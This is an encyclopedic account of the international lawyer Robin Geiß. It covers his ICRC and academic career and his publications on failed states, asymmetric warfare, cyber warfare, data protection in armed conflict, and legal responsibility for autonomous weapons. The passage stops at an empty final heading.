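# Robin Geiß: legal career, publications and work as director of UNIDIR

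## Legal training and work for the Red Cross

Robin Geiß, born in 1974, is a German international lawyer who has directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, since April 2021. He was previously a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based organization that promotes and develops the law of war, in 2004–2005 and again from 2007 to 2010. He held a chair at the University of Potsdam from 2011 to 2013, moved to Glasgow in 2013 and took up the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law in Geneva in 2020. The original spelling of his surname is Geiß, but the UN uses Geiss, and the publication list on the University of Glasgow's page *Professor Robin Geiss* uses both.

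### International humanitarian law

Much of Geiß's work concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. It limits how the parties may fight a war and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in the fighting. It applies to both sides, whoever started the war. The main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their two Additional Protocols of 1977.

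Three rules govern most decisions to attack. Under the rule of distinction, a party may aim only at fighters and military objectives, so it may shell a barracks but not the housing estate beside it. Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, as when an air force destroys a full apartment block to hit one parked lorry. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, for instance by bombing an arms factory at night, when the workers have gone home.

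The ICRC cannot enforce these rules. It visits detainees, talks confidentially with the warring parties and reminds them of their duties. Its legal advisers support this work by judging whether a situation amounts to an armed conflict and which rules apply, and by answering questions from colleagues in the field. They also help governments write the treaties into national law and prepare the ICRC's position when states negotiate new rules.

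### Education and the book on failed states

Geiß studied law in Bielefeld, Edinburgh and Kiel, held a scholarship from the German National Merit Foundation, and passed both German state examinations. Students take the first at the end of university study and the second after about two years of practical training in courts, prosecutors' offices, public administration and law firms. Passing the second qualifies them to become judges, public prosecutors or attorneys. Geiß received his doctorate from Kiel in 2003 and a master's degree in law (LL.M.) from New York University in 2004.

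Rainer Hofmann supervised Geiß's doctoral thesis, which the Berlin publisher Duncker & Humblot published in German as *"Failed States"* (2005). In international law, a state needs a territory, a population and a government in effective control. According to the ICRC's casebook entry *Failed states*, a state fails when that government "fades away". Geiß examined what happens to treaties, human rights duties and the rules on responsibility, which all presuppose a government to carry them out, when a state no longer has one.

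He began with Somalia and Liberia, whose collapse had caught the world's attention, and then examined six further crises: Lebanon, Albania, Sierra Leone, Rwanda, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Only Afghanistan between 1992 and 1996 joined the first two on his list. His definition has two parts. State authority has gone, which shows in the loss of the state's monopoly on force, and the people can no longer exercise their right to govern themselves. Ingo Liebach's review in *Buchbesprechungen* (2006) sets out the legal consequences that Geiß drew:

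- The failed state remains a state as long as there is a reasonable prospect that effective government will return. It keeps its sovereignty, and the ban on the use of force still protects it. What it has lost is the capacity to act.
- Its treaty obligations are suspended because circumstances have changed fundamentally. They do not end.
- Its human rights obligations continue. Armed groups have no general human rights duties of their own, but they must observe at least the minimum rules of IHL in Article 3, which is common to all four Geneva Conventions.
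- State responsibility, meaning the rules that decide when a state must answer for a breach of international law, finds nothing to attach to. The state has no officials left, and the acts of private persons do not count as its own.
- The UN Security Council may treat the collapse as a threat to world peace.

Liebach found the book convincing throughout and counted it as only the third German monograph on the subject. He thought it debatable whether Lebanon at the time of the Syrian intervention in 1976 and Albania in March 1997 were failed states. The term "failed state" also bothered him, because it can be applied to a tyranny and has a post-colonial condescension. He wanted more on military intervention without the Council's authority, on which he had published a book in 2004.

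Marie von Engelhardt, a doctoral researcher at Giessen, raised a more awkward objection in *Die Völkerrechtswissenschaft und der Umgang mit Failed States* (2012), a review of a later book on collapsed states. She wrote that most of the legal literature, including Geiß's study, deals only with total collapse, which post-colonial states have hardly ever undergone. Geiß's own results support her, since five of his eight cases fell outside the definition. Countries where a government survives but controls little are more common, and a theory about the complete absence of government is less useful for them.

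### Two periods at the ICRC

Geiß worked in the ICRC's Legal Division in Geneva in 2004–2005 and in Geneva and New York from 2007 to 2010, according to *Robin Geiss*, a United Nations biography from the time of his appointment to UNIDIR. At the end of 2006, he was a research fellow with the law professor Meinhard Hilf at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg.

He also served as the ICRC's delegate to the UN Human Rights Council, the body of 47 states in Geneva that examines human rights around the world. The ICRC is an observer there, so its delegate can speak and lobby but not vote. Neither Glasgow's page nor UNIDIR's *Robin Geiss* dates this role, but the UN created the Council only in 2006, which suggests he held the role during his second period at the ICRC.

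In 2005 Geiß called for economic sanctions to include clauses suspending them automatically on humanitarian grounds, and for regular monitoring of their effects. In 2008 he wrote about the protection of journalists in war. In 2009 he and Knut Dörmann wrote about how states incorporate "grave breaches", the violations of the Geneva Conventions that they must prosecute, into their own criminal law. The same year he returned to the subject of his thesis with a piece on armed violence in fragile states, which the ICRC's casebook lists as further reading. By 2010 he was writing about the duties of organised armed groups and attacks through computer networks.

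### "Asymmetric conflict structures" (2006)

*Asymmetric conflict structures* (Geiß, 2006) best shows his thinking in these years. It dates from his time in Hamburg, though it appeared in the ICRC's own journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Geiß asked how an asymmetric conflict, in which one side has far superior weapons and technology, affects each side's reasons for obeying the law.

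Geiß starts with the kind of war that the drafters of the older treaties mostly had in mind, between state armies of roughly equal strength. Each army has about as much to lose as to gain by breaking the rules, because the other can respond the same way. Lawyers call this mutual interest reciprocity. Geiß cites the international lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger, who observed that the laws of war protected people best in limited wars between comparable powers, such as the Crimean War, and that the weaker side often broke them in wars fought to the bitter end. Losing armies have always been tempted to break the rules, but usually late in a war or in a single battle that was going badly.

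Geiß argues that in a very unequal war the temptation exists from the first day, because the weaker side cannot win by military means. He cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the coalition flew more than 20,000 sorties and lost seven aircraft to enemy fire, while the Iraqi air force reportedly never took off.

The weaker side can exploit the rule of distinction by using the protection civilians enjoy as cover. Many Iraqi soldiers reportedly threw away their uniforms. That is lawful as long as they do not attack while posing as civilians (they only lose the privileges of combatants), but when a whole army does it, the enemy can no longer tell whom it may shoot. Other tactics were plainly illegal. Hezbollah hid rockets in residential districts of Lebanon in 2006, and the Ba'ath Party's building in Basra bore the ICRC's emblem. During the battle of Fallujah in November 2004, fighters reportedly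 used sixty of the city's hundred mosques as bases. Geiß considers direct attacks on civilians the most extreme of these tactics, which bring the war into the stronger state's homes and onto its television screens.

The stronger side is then likely to relax its reading of proportionality. Concern for civilians will probably prevail if an enemy uses human shields only occasionally, but if it uses them systematically, commanders may feel compelled to attack no matter how many civilians die. Geiß saw confirmation in the Israeli government's explanation of the deaths in Lebanon, that no civilians would have been hurt if Hezbollah had kept its arsenal away from populated areas. He also criticized American and British conduct in Iraq. He considered the use of cluster munitions in populated areas, and strikes on Iraqi leaders that killed many civilians, to be partly indiscriminate and arguably a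 breach of the duty to take precautions.

The duty to identify targets correctly requires more of a better-equipped army. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to do what is "feasible", and an army with good sensors can verify more than an army without them. India's delegates pointed this out during the negotiations of the 1970s, and states still accepted the wording. Geiß describes the duty as a due diligence obligation, which means that attackers must take the care a reasonable actor would take to prevent harm, but need not guarantee a result.

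Military necessity was historically a restraint, although many people take it for a licence. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, allowed only lawful measures that were indispensable "for securing the ends of the war", and lawyers took those ends to be the enemy's military defeat. Asymmetric conflict weakens this limit. The weaker party cannot hope for military victory and wants to put political pressure on its enemy, while a state fighting a group that it regards as terrorist may want to eradicate the group. Once the aim has no clear military limit, Geiß warns, "potentially anything could be justified as necessary". Necessity is also one side of the proportionality calculation, so a looser idea of it reduces civilians' protection there too.

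Reciprocity now weakens restraint, because each side becomes less restrained when the other violates the rules. Since 1949, states have tried to prevent this by making many humanitarian duties independent of the enemy's conduct, most clearly in common Article 3. But some protections in the rules on combat are still conditional. A hospital loses its protection if a party uses it to harm the enemy, and civilians lose theirs while they take a direct part in the fighting. A frustrated army can stretch such exceptions without openly breaking the law. When France and Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, they declared that the duty to presume a person civilian in case of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

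Geiß calls a spiral of mutual violations a worst case and does not conclude that the whole system is about to fail. In wars between states, he expects the stronger side to keep complying for the most part, because it wants legitimacy and can tolerate the enemy's tricks. He worries more about cross-border conflicts between states and armed groups such as al-Qaeda, where he sees few incentives for either side to comply. He therefore advises caution in extending IHL to counter-terrorism that resembles police work. IHL permits more killing than peacetime law does, and he thinks it needs a minimum of symmetry between the parties to restrain anyone.

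The mechanism is plausible, and the French and British declarations are good evidence that states want room for manoeuvre. Geiß's historical claim that violations seem more systematic "than ever before" is weaker, because he offers recent examples but no count of violations across earlier and later wars. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the misconduct in Iraq came from the imbalance and how much from the character of the regime. Civil wars also complicate his argument. They have nearly always been unequal, yet he concedes that rebel movements such as the ANC in South Africa promised to respect IHL because they wanted recognition. Groups in unequal wars can evidently still have a reason to obey, at least if they hope to govern one day.

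Geiß cites the journal's editor-in-chief, Pfanner, who had already written in *Asymmetrical warfare from the perspective of humanitarian law and humanitarian action* (2005) that the expectation of reciprocity is often illusory in asymmetrical wars. After leaving the ICRC, Geiß returned to the problem with Michael Siegrist. Their paper *Has the armed conflict in Afghanistan affected the rules on the conduct of hostilities?* (2011) examined the fighting there since 2001 and described a battlefield whose limits in space and time had blurred, along with the line between civilians and fighters.

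### The 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention

In 2016 the ICRC published a new commentary on the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded and sick soldiers on land. The University of Glasgow lists Geiß as author of the entries on common Article 3 and Article 15, and as co-author, with Helen Durham, of the entry on Article 12.

Common Article 3 is the only article in the four Conventions written specifically for wars that are not between states, which are most wars today. It requires both governments and armed groups to treat humanely anyone who is not fighting or has stopped fighting, and it forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a fair trial. Article 12 requires the parties to respect and care for the wounded and sick of either side, and only medical urgency can justify treating one person before another. Article 15 requires them to search for and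 collect the wounded, and to search for the dead so that nobody robs the bodies.

These provisions are brief, and much depends on how lawyers interpret them. A commentary goes through a treaty article by article and explains each phrase using the negotiations, later practice and court decisions. The ICRC's interpretation does not bind states, but judges, military lawyers and ministries consult it, often first. The earlier series, edited by Jean Pictet, dated from the 1950s, so the new volume had to cover some six decades of wars and judgments. Geiß had relied on Pictet's volumes in 2006 to support the point that a state's duties under the Conventions do not lapse because its enemy ignores them.

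## Professorships, books and editorial work

After leaving the ICRC, Geiß became Professor of Public International and European Law at the University of Potsdam in 2011. There he wrote the first of several papers with Henning Lahmann, and he joined an EU-funded research group that studied the unintended effects of measures against the drug trade.

In 2013 he moved to Glasgow as Professor of International Law and Security. He led the law school's research group on conflict and security and directed the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security. According to the University of Glasgow, he ran a master's programme in international law and security and set up a dual degree in the law and politics of global security with an institute in Barcelona. He was the founding director of a master's in the international law of global security, peace and development under Erasmus Mundus, an EU scheme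 that supports degrees taught jointly by universities in different countries.

From 2014 to 2017 Geiß also directed a research project at the Freie Universität Berlin on security in "areas of limited statehood", places where a government exists but cannot enforce its decisions. Von Engelhardt had found this situation missing from Geiß's thesis.

The United Nations lists shorter stays by Geiß in Bochum and Berlin in 2016 and in Vienna in 2017. He also taught as a visiting professor at Sciences Po's school of international affairs in Paris between 2017 and 2021.

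In January 2020 Geiß succeeded Noam Lubell as Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy, while keeping his chair in Glasgow. In the Geneva Academy's *Robin Geiß is the New Swiss IHL Chair* (2020), he predicted that new technologies would "revolutionize the ways wars are fought". He planned research, expert meetings and a lecture series on disruptive military technologies, mainly cyber warfare and military AI, but also quantum computing, biotechnology and human enhancement. He left for UNIDIR in April 2021 and is still an affiliate professor at Glasgow.

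### Books and shorter publications

The University of Glasgow lists 130 publications by Geiß. About two dozen are commentary entries on individual provisions of Article 8, which defines war crimes in the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. He wrote most of these entries with Andreas Zimmermann.

His books deal with several different problems:

- **Piracy off a failed state.** *Piracy and Armed Robbery at Sea* (2011), with Anna Petrig, sets out the law for the naval operations off Somalia, including when foreign warships may stop and arrest suspected pirates and how states can prosecute them. It returns to one of the countries in his thesis.
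- **The making of IHL.** *Humanizing the Laws of War* (2017), which he edited with Zimmermann and Stefanie Haumer, examines how the Red Cross has shaped the law. Geiß and Zimmermann wrote the chapter on the ICRC, which has no power to make treaties but has influenced many of them.
- **Several bodies of law at once.** *The Legal Pluriverse Surrounding Multinational Military Operations* (2020), edited with Heike Krieger, is about missions in which troops from different countries serve together. Each contingent brings its own national law, and international rules apply on top of it.
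- **Security beyond war.** *The Oxford Handbook of the International Law of Global Security* (2021), edited with Nils Melzer and two Glasgow colleagues, surveys the law on threats to international security, of which war is only one.

He also co-edited a book on autonomous weapons in 2016 and co-wrote a German introduction to IHL in 2020. His articles cover a wider range of subjects, including Russia's annexation of Crimea and the UN drug conventions. In 2012 he took up a question left over from his work on asymmetric war: whether an army may count its own soldiers' safety as a military advantage when it weighs civilian harm. Two chapters from 2015 concern states' duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions.

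### Cyber warfare and the principle of distinction (2012)

By 2012 there was wide agreement that international humanitarian law applies to military hacking. Lawyers argued mainly about when a cyber operation amounts to an armed conflict and when it counts as an "attack", since on the majority view the principles of distinction and proportionality restrict only attacks. Geiß and Lahmann (2012), in *Cyber Warfare*, asked what these rules would achieve once they applied, and concluded that distinction would protect very little of the internet.

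An army that hacks a power plant to destroy it must ask the same legal questions as one that bombs it. The questions become difficult when the target is the network itself. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage at the time. A house becomes a target when troops sleep in it. An ocean liner becomes a target while a navy is converting it into a troopship, because "purpose" covers intended future use.

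Soldiers and civilians use the same networks. Geiß and Lahmann cite an estimate that about 98 per cent of US government communications travel over networks that civilians own and operate. Computers split each message into packets, which may take different routes through servers, routers, cables and satellites. Even the sender typically cannot predict these routes. An attacker may also hijack thousands or millions of private computers and run them as a botnet. All this equipment contributes to military action, so the enemy may treat it as a target.

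Unlike the air a fighter jet flies through, cyberspace consists of machines that can themselves be targets, and most of them serve civilians. On the usual view, any military use turns the whole object into a military objective, even if the armed forces use only 0.1 per cent of a server's capacity. The law would then permit an attack on almost any part of the network, even though a hacker may be able to hit one military system very precisely.

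Geiß and Lahmann look for limits within Article 52 and find them weak. When in doubt, attackers must presume that an object is civilian, but only if it is "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", and the military uses the networks all the time. Another possible limit is that destroying a cable brings no advantage if the traffic takes another route. They reply that barracks remain a target even if the enemy has others, and that an attacker can degrade a network without shutting down the internet. The ICRC has since given the rerouting argument more weight. It also says it would be "a matter of serious concern" if military use stripped many parts of cyberspace of their protection.

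They then consider remedies outside the definition:

| Remedy | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| A narrower definition of military targets in cyberspace | Unlikely, because the recent trend is to widen the definition. Separate rules for cyberspace would also fragment IHL. |
| A duty to use only reversible attacks on mainly civilian systems | Often sensible strategy, but it is "utopian" to expect states to accept a strict duty. |
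| Immunity for vital servers and exchange points, modelled on Article 56 | Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, whose destruction releases dangerous forces. A network failure is rarely as deadly. |
| Separate military and civilian networks, based on Article 58(a) | The best protection, but the article concerns civilian objects located near military ones. Here they are the same objects, and IHL does not forbid shared use. |
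| "Digital safe havens" that both sides leave to civilians | These need an agreement, and an army whose own network had failed would probably break it. |
| Back-up systems for power and communications, based on Article 58(c) | States already have this duty as far as it is feasible. |

Back-ups reduce the harm from an attack but do not make it unlawful. Geiß and Lahmann rely on proportionality for a legal limit on attacks. It counts civilian deaths, injuries and "damage to civilian objects" as harm. They imagine an attacker who disables a server with 10 per cent military and 90 per cent civilian use but does not break the hardware. If "damage" means physical destruction, the attacker would have to count a single wrecked car but could ignore the disconnection of millions of households, unless it foreseeably led to deaths, injuries or physical damage.

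They propose that "damage" should include loss of function. Article 52 distinguishes "destruction" from "neutralization", whereas the proportionality rule uses the broader word "damage", which can cover both. The rule is meant to protect civilians, and a long outage may hurt them more than a broken machine.

This is a sensible reading of "damage", but the treaty refers to damage to *civilian objects*, and the server in their example has become a military objective. They need a further step, such as arguing that the households have lost the use of their own equipment. They support their proposal by analogy with the bombing of power stations, where some lawyers had already argued that attackers must count the foreseeable effects on civilians. The proposal also depends on the attacking state's judgment. Proportionality forbids only excessive harm, so a large enough military advantage could still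 justify a nationwide outage.

### The Tallinn Manual (2013)

While at Potsdam, Geiß was one of the twenty lawyers who wrote the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), a set of rules with commentary on how existing international law applies to cyber warfare. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, invited the group, and the work took three years. The ICRC, a NATO command and US Cyber Command sent observers. Schmitt, the general editor, wrote in the manual that it was needed because states did not know how far, or in what way, international law governed cyber operations.

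The manual does not bind any state. The experts took part in a personal capacity, and the organizers chose them for their expertise without trying to represent the world's regions. A presentation at the University of Hamburg (2013), which lists Geiß in the core group, describes the manual as expressing only the experts' views.

Gill, Geiß and colleagues (2022) made such manuals the theme of *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law 2020*. In the editorial, Terry Gill, a member of the Tallinn group, writes that experts produce them partly because states find it hard to agree on new rules. He asks how much authority the manuals deserve and whether their methods ensure an impartial reading of the law. Geiß and Anni Pues joined this debate in 2021 with a reply to the legal scholar Wouter Werner.

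### Protection of data in armed conflict (2021)

*Twenty years on* (2022), by lawyers who have worked in the ICRC's Legal Division, lists the protection of civilian data among the questions states and experts still disagree on. In *Protection of Data in Armed Conflict* (2021), Geiß and Lahmann argue that lawyers have framed this question too narrowly.

They begin with invented cases. In one, an army encrypts a hospital's patient files and demands that the enemy withdraw its troops from an island. In another, hackers read the emails of a state oil company, discover that two employees are gay in a country where this is a crime, and leak this to newspapers. In a third, an army learns from stolen phone records of a politician's affair, then blackmails the politician into voting against a troop increase. In the last two cases, the computers keep working and nobody deletes any files.

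Geiß and Lahmann adopt the legal scholar Heather Harrison Dinniss's distinction between operational-level and content-level data. Operational-level data is the code that makes a machine work. Content-level data is information that people can read, such as a medical record or when and where someone sent an email. Almost every cyber operation interferes with code, but the target is the machine, just as someone who blows up a bridge is attacking the bridge and not its molecules. Lawyers can therefore judge such operations by their consequences.

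Content is a harder case. IHL already protects medical data, so the attack on the hospital's files is unlawful whatever its consequences. For most other content, the dispute is about whether data is an "object", because the rules on targeting protect only civilian objects and people. Schmitt argues that data is not an object, because an object must be visible and tangible, and that states would not want to give up deleting data, which may be a less lethal way to defeat an enemy. Kubo Mačák disagrees. The 1987 ICRC commentary, on which the narrow view relies, was meant to exclude abstract things such as civilian morale and was not written with computer files in mind. France has sided with Mačák's view.

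Geiß and Lahmann use the distinction in information security between the integrity, availability and confidentiality of data to show that deciding whether data is an object would settle little. If it is, deleting data (a loss of integrity) counts as an attack, but blocking access to it (a loss of availability) may not. Copying data violates its confidentiality but leaves it intact, so the rules on attacks would not cover the leak or the blackmail even if Mačák were right.

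Geiß and Lahmann therefore suggest starting from data protection law and asking which data deserves protection in war, whether or not it counts as an object. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and this information is no less sensitive in wartime. The regulation does not apply to national security, so states would need a new rule. Geiß and Lahmann consider a ban on wartime espionage inconceivable, but suggest that states could prohibit publishing sensitive personal data or using it for blackmail.

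In 2012 the same two authors rejected new concepts for cyberspace because they would fragment the law and states would not accept them. The 2021 article does not explain why states would be more willing to accept new concepts now. It identifies the gap convincingly but offers questions for discussion and no draft rule. In February 2021 they also wrote a Geneva Academy working paper, *Protecting the Global Information Space in Times of Armed Conflict*, on how IHL limits digital information operations.

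### The study group and the Yearbook

The International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, set up a study group on the conduct of hostilities in 2011. Gill chaired it, and Geiß and Robert Heinsch were its rapporteurs. The group first met in Sofia in 2012. Its interim report, published in April 2014, covered the relationship between IHL and human rights law, new weapons and the basic principles of IHL. In 2015 the group formed three working groups, on military objectives, proportionality and precautions in attack. It presented its final report, *The conduct of hostilities and international humanitarian law*, in Johannesburg in August 2016. The association's *The conduct of hostilities under international humanitarian law* gives November 2017 as the end of the project.

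Geiß and Gill also worked together on the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, which the T.M.C. Asser Press in The Hague publishes. The dates given for Geiß's editorship vary because each volume appears after the year it covers. Glasgow lists him as an editor from volume 15, which covers 2012 and came out in 2014. The last volume to name him is volume 23, which covers 2020 and came out in 2022, although Gill had already wished him well at UNIDIR in a farewell editorial of July 2021. *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law, Volume 24 (2021)* (Krieger, Kalmanovitz and colleagues, 2023) no longer lists him as an editor. It is therefore fair to date his editorship from 2014 to 2021.

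### Advice to governments and courts

Geiß has advised the UN, NATO, the World Health Organization and the German Foreign Office, among others. Glasgow's profile also lists advice in proceedings before the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states, without identifying the case. His published work on the court deals with revision, the procedure by which a state can ask it to reopen a judgment because of a newly discovered, decisive fact. He wrote an article on revision in 2003 and, with Zimmermann, the 2012 commentary on Article 61 of the court's Statute, which governs the procedure.

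## His legal argument on autonomous weapons

Much of Geiß's advice to governments has concerned autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Some existing weapons nearly fit this description. Rauch (2020), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und Völkerrecht*, describes the Harpy drone, which searches a set area for enemy radar stations and can attack them by itself if its operators enabled this before take-off. Stationary armed robots on the Korean border detect people with sensors and fire once a soldier approves. They also have a mode for firing without a soldier's approval, which the military has reportedly not activated.

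States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols include a ban on blinding lasers. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal group of government experts first met in late 2017. At the 2014 meeting, experts discussed "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people keep real control over how a weapon selects and attacks targets. Campaign groups, including the British organization Article 36 in 2013, had introduced the phrase. The talks work by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty.

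### The 2015 study

Geiß set out his position in *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a study for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation. He used the term "critical decisions" for those that affect a person's life, bodily integrity or other important legal interests. He argued that states may not leave these decisions to completely autonomous systems, and that a human must always have the final decision over life and death. He wanted Germany to press, at the UN and elsewhere if necessary, for the highest possible degree of human control over critical decisions and for a binding ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons. He wrote that no such weapons existed yet, but that the trend towards more autonomy was clear.

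His ethical reason is human dignity. As Rauch reports it, Geiß argues that algorithms lack judgment, compassion and mercy, so a person targeted by a machine becomes the "mere object of a mathematically calculated decision to kill". Researchers at SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin, make the same argument and add that technical improvements cannot solve the problem. The argument would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. In a volume that Geiß edited, Christof Heyns, who had investigated unlawful killings for the UN, accepted this consequence because he did not regard human rights as a matter of numbers.

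It is harder to explain why the objection does not also apply to other long-range weapons. A gunner who shells a position twenty kilometres away does not see the victims as individuals either. The difference has to be that a human being decided to kill them, and people may disagree about how much this matters to the victims' dignity.

Geiß's legal argument concerns the three rules on attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction often depends on interpreting human behaviour, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Geiß points out that it is difficult to program rules for ambiguous situations that nobody can foresee. Proportionality requires a value judgment in each case, and he doubts that a machine can make one. The duty to take precautions lasts from the planning of an attack to its end, which is a problem if nobody is monitoring the attack when the situation changes.

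The roboticist Ronald Arkin and Schmitt, the editor of the *Tallinn Manual*, are more optimistic. Machines feel no fear or anger and do not need to shoot early to save themselves. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack against IHL before the weapon fires. Rauch considers it an open question whether machines can follow these rules, and expects proportionality to be harder than distinction. Unlike his argument from dignity, Geiß's legal reasons therefore depend on how good the technology becomes.

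Geiß also found a gap in criminal law. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and did not act. Geiß rejects extending this article to machines, because they behave less predictably than human subordinates. It is hard to say that commanders should have known about a violation unless they saw it happen. He proposed new offences that would punish people for creating the danger, much as the law punishes drunk drivers who have not hit anyone. Rauch objects that this would require a new treaty or an amendment to the Rome Statute, and doubts that states will agree to either.

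### The 2016 statement to the CCW experts

Geiß thought the responsibility of states was easier to establish. He discussed it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Risk Management and State Responsibility*, his statement to the third CCW meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016.

The law usually holds people accountable for what they could control or foresee. A driver must answer for steering onto the pavement, and also for setting off with obviously worn brakes. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its users can control or foresee what it does. Geiß notes that self-driving cars raise the same problem. He denies that the problem makes an "accountability gap" inevitable, and sees no need to make robots legal persons, because a state or a human being can answer for what a robot does.

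Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The treaty prescribes no procedure, so each state designs its own review. Geiß considers the review an important first step, since a weapon that cannot comply with IHL must not enter service. But any weapon can malfunction in combat, and he expects autonomous ones to carry a higher risk even after thorough testing, because nobody can be sure how they will behave on the battlefield. He calls this "predictable unpredictability".

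Geiß concludes that a state that gains a military advantage from an autonomous weapon should also answer for it when things go wrong. This argument is about fairness and does not by itself establish legal responsibility. Under the general rules, a state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

Geiß sees no difficulty with attribution. Soldiers are organs of the state, so if a member of State A's armed forces sends a robot into combat, everything the robot does counts as an act of State A. The robot's autonomy makes no difference as long as human beings decide whether to deploy it. According to Rauch, participants at the meeting generally agreed that states must take responsibility for the weapons they use.

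Establishing a breach can be harder. A state breaches some rules as soon as the prohibited event occurs, whatever anyone intended, but other rules require fault, which means intent, recklessness or negligence. Geiß says it is not fully settled which rules require fault, and he gives no examples. An unauthorized flight through a neutral country's airspace probably breaches the law without any fault, whereas the ban on making civilians the object of attack arguably requires intent. A robot has no intentions and cannot be negligent. If no human was at fault either, it may be impossible to hold the state responsible under a rule that requires fault.

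Geiß proposes two remedies and would ideally combine them. One is a liability regime in which the victim does not have to prove fault. This could be strict liability, where fault is irrelevant, or presumed liability, where the state must prove it was not at fault. Strict liability already exists for other dangerous activities. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state must pay for damage its falling satellite causes on the ground, however careful it was. Geiß also cites the carmaker Volvo, which had promised to be "fully liable" for accidents caused by its self-driving technology.

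The other remedy concerns what a state does before it deploys the weapon. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to respect the Conventions and to ensure respect for them in all circumstances. Geiß derives a due diligence obligation from this article to reduce the risk of violations, similar to the one he had found in Article 57 in 2006. Possible precautions include automatic shut-off devices, live monitoring and cautious programming, such as a rule that the robot may only return fire. A state must do more as the risk increases, so it would have to do little for a robot in a fixed area without people and a great deal for one in a busy city.

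Armies have mostly stayed at the safer end of this scale. The ICRC (2026) reports that they already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that these limits are loosening.

Reasonable care is hard to judge for a new technology because nobody has much experience with it. Geiß warns that the duties will remain "empty shells" until states specify them. He does not explain how states that cannot agree on a definition of these weapons would agree on the precautions.

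### The tested weapon that breaks the law

To illustrate the problem, Geiß describes a commander who deploys a thoroughly tested and properly authorized autonomous weapon, which unexpectedly violates IHL in a complex, fast-changing battle. Nothing suggests that the commander acted with intent or negligence, and the system is so complex that it may be hard to prove what went wrong.

He leaves the violation open. Suppose that the weapon fires on a bus full of civilians. The attack is attributable to the state because its commander deployed the weapon, and the result then depends on the legal basis:

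| Legal basis | Deciding question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rule that does not require fault | Did the attack violate the rule? | The state is responsible. |
| Existing rule that requires fault | Did a human being act with intent, recklessness or negligence? | The state probably escapes responsibility. |
| Strict liability | Did the weapon cause the unlawful harm? | The state is liable, however careful it was. |
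| Presumed liability | Can the state prove that nobody was at fault? | The state escapes if its test records and orders prove this. If the cause remains unclear, it is probably liable. |
| Due diligence duties | Did the state take the precautions that the risk required? | The state is responsible if, for example, it should have monitored the weapon live and did not. If it did everything required, it is not. |

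Presumed liability helps victims who cannot find out what happened inside the machine, but a state can still clear itself by proving it was careful. Due diligence duties may prevent the attack, but they have the same limit, so only strict liability covers accidents that happen despite a state's care.

Strict liability is also the hardest remedy to adapt to war. It can cover all the damage from a satellite crash because none of that damage is intended. Weapons are meant to cause damage, and much of it is lawful, including some harm to civilians. A court would still have to separate lawful from unlawful harm before awarding compensation. Geiß concedes that the idea needs further thought for this reason. Rauch adds that strict liability would require a new international agreement.

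### The ban and the 2016 statement

In Geneva, Geiß said that two opposing views on autonomous weapons both "go too far". One was that the weapons should be banned because of their risks, and the other was that the risks that remain after an Article 36 review are generally acceptable. He had called for a ban himself six months earlier.

Geiß still held this view on 18 April 2016, when he spoke at NATO headquarters in Brussels just after the Geneva meeting. According to the University of Glasgow School of Law's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016), he told the audience that a human being must always control decisions about who lives and who dies.

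The two positions are mostly compatible. In Geneva he rejected a ban based on risk, whereas the ban he proposed in 2015 rests largely on dignity, which would be at stake even if the weapon worked perfectly. His ban also covers only completely autonomous lethal weapons, while the Geneva statement is about autonomous weapons in general, including those that operate where there are no people. And when he said in Geneva that deploying such weapons is not unlawful in itself, he was describing existing law, not the law he had argued for in 2015.

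In Geneva he said that a robot in a busy city would require very strict precautions, which implies that a state could lawfully use one there if it took them. The statement does not mention that the 2015 study would forbid such a robot, whatever the precautions, if it chose which people to kill. His wording also became slightly weaker. In 2015 he demanded a human being's "final decision and control", but in Brussels he demanded only control. A supervisor who can stop an attack but does not approve it might meet the Brussels demand but not the 2015 one.

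In 2015, Geiß asked for both a ban on autonomous weapons and a duty of human control. The duty was the more realistic request, since a ban needs a definition of the banned weapon, which the CCW meetings had failed to produce. In *Stepping back from the brink*, the political scientist Frank Sauer treats the two as different approaches and says that most people now expect any new treaty to take the form of a duty.

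### Human Rights Watch and the states that reject new law

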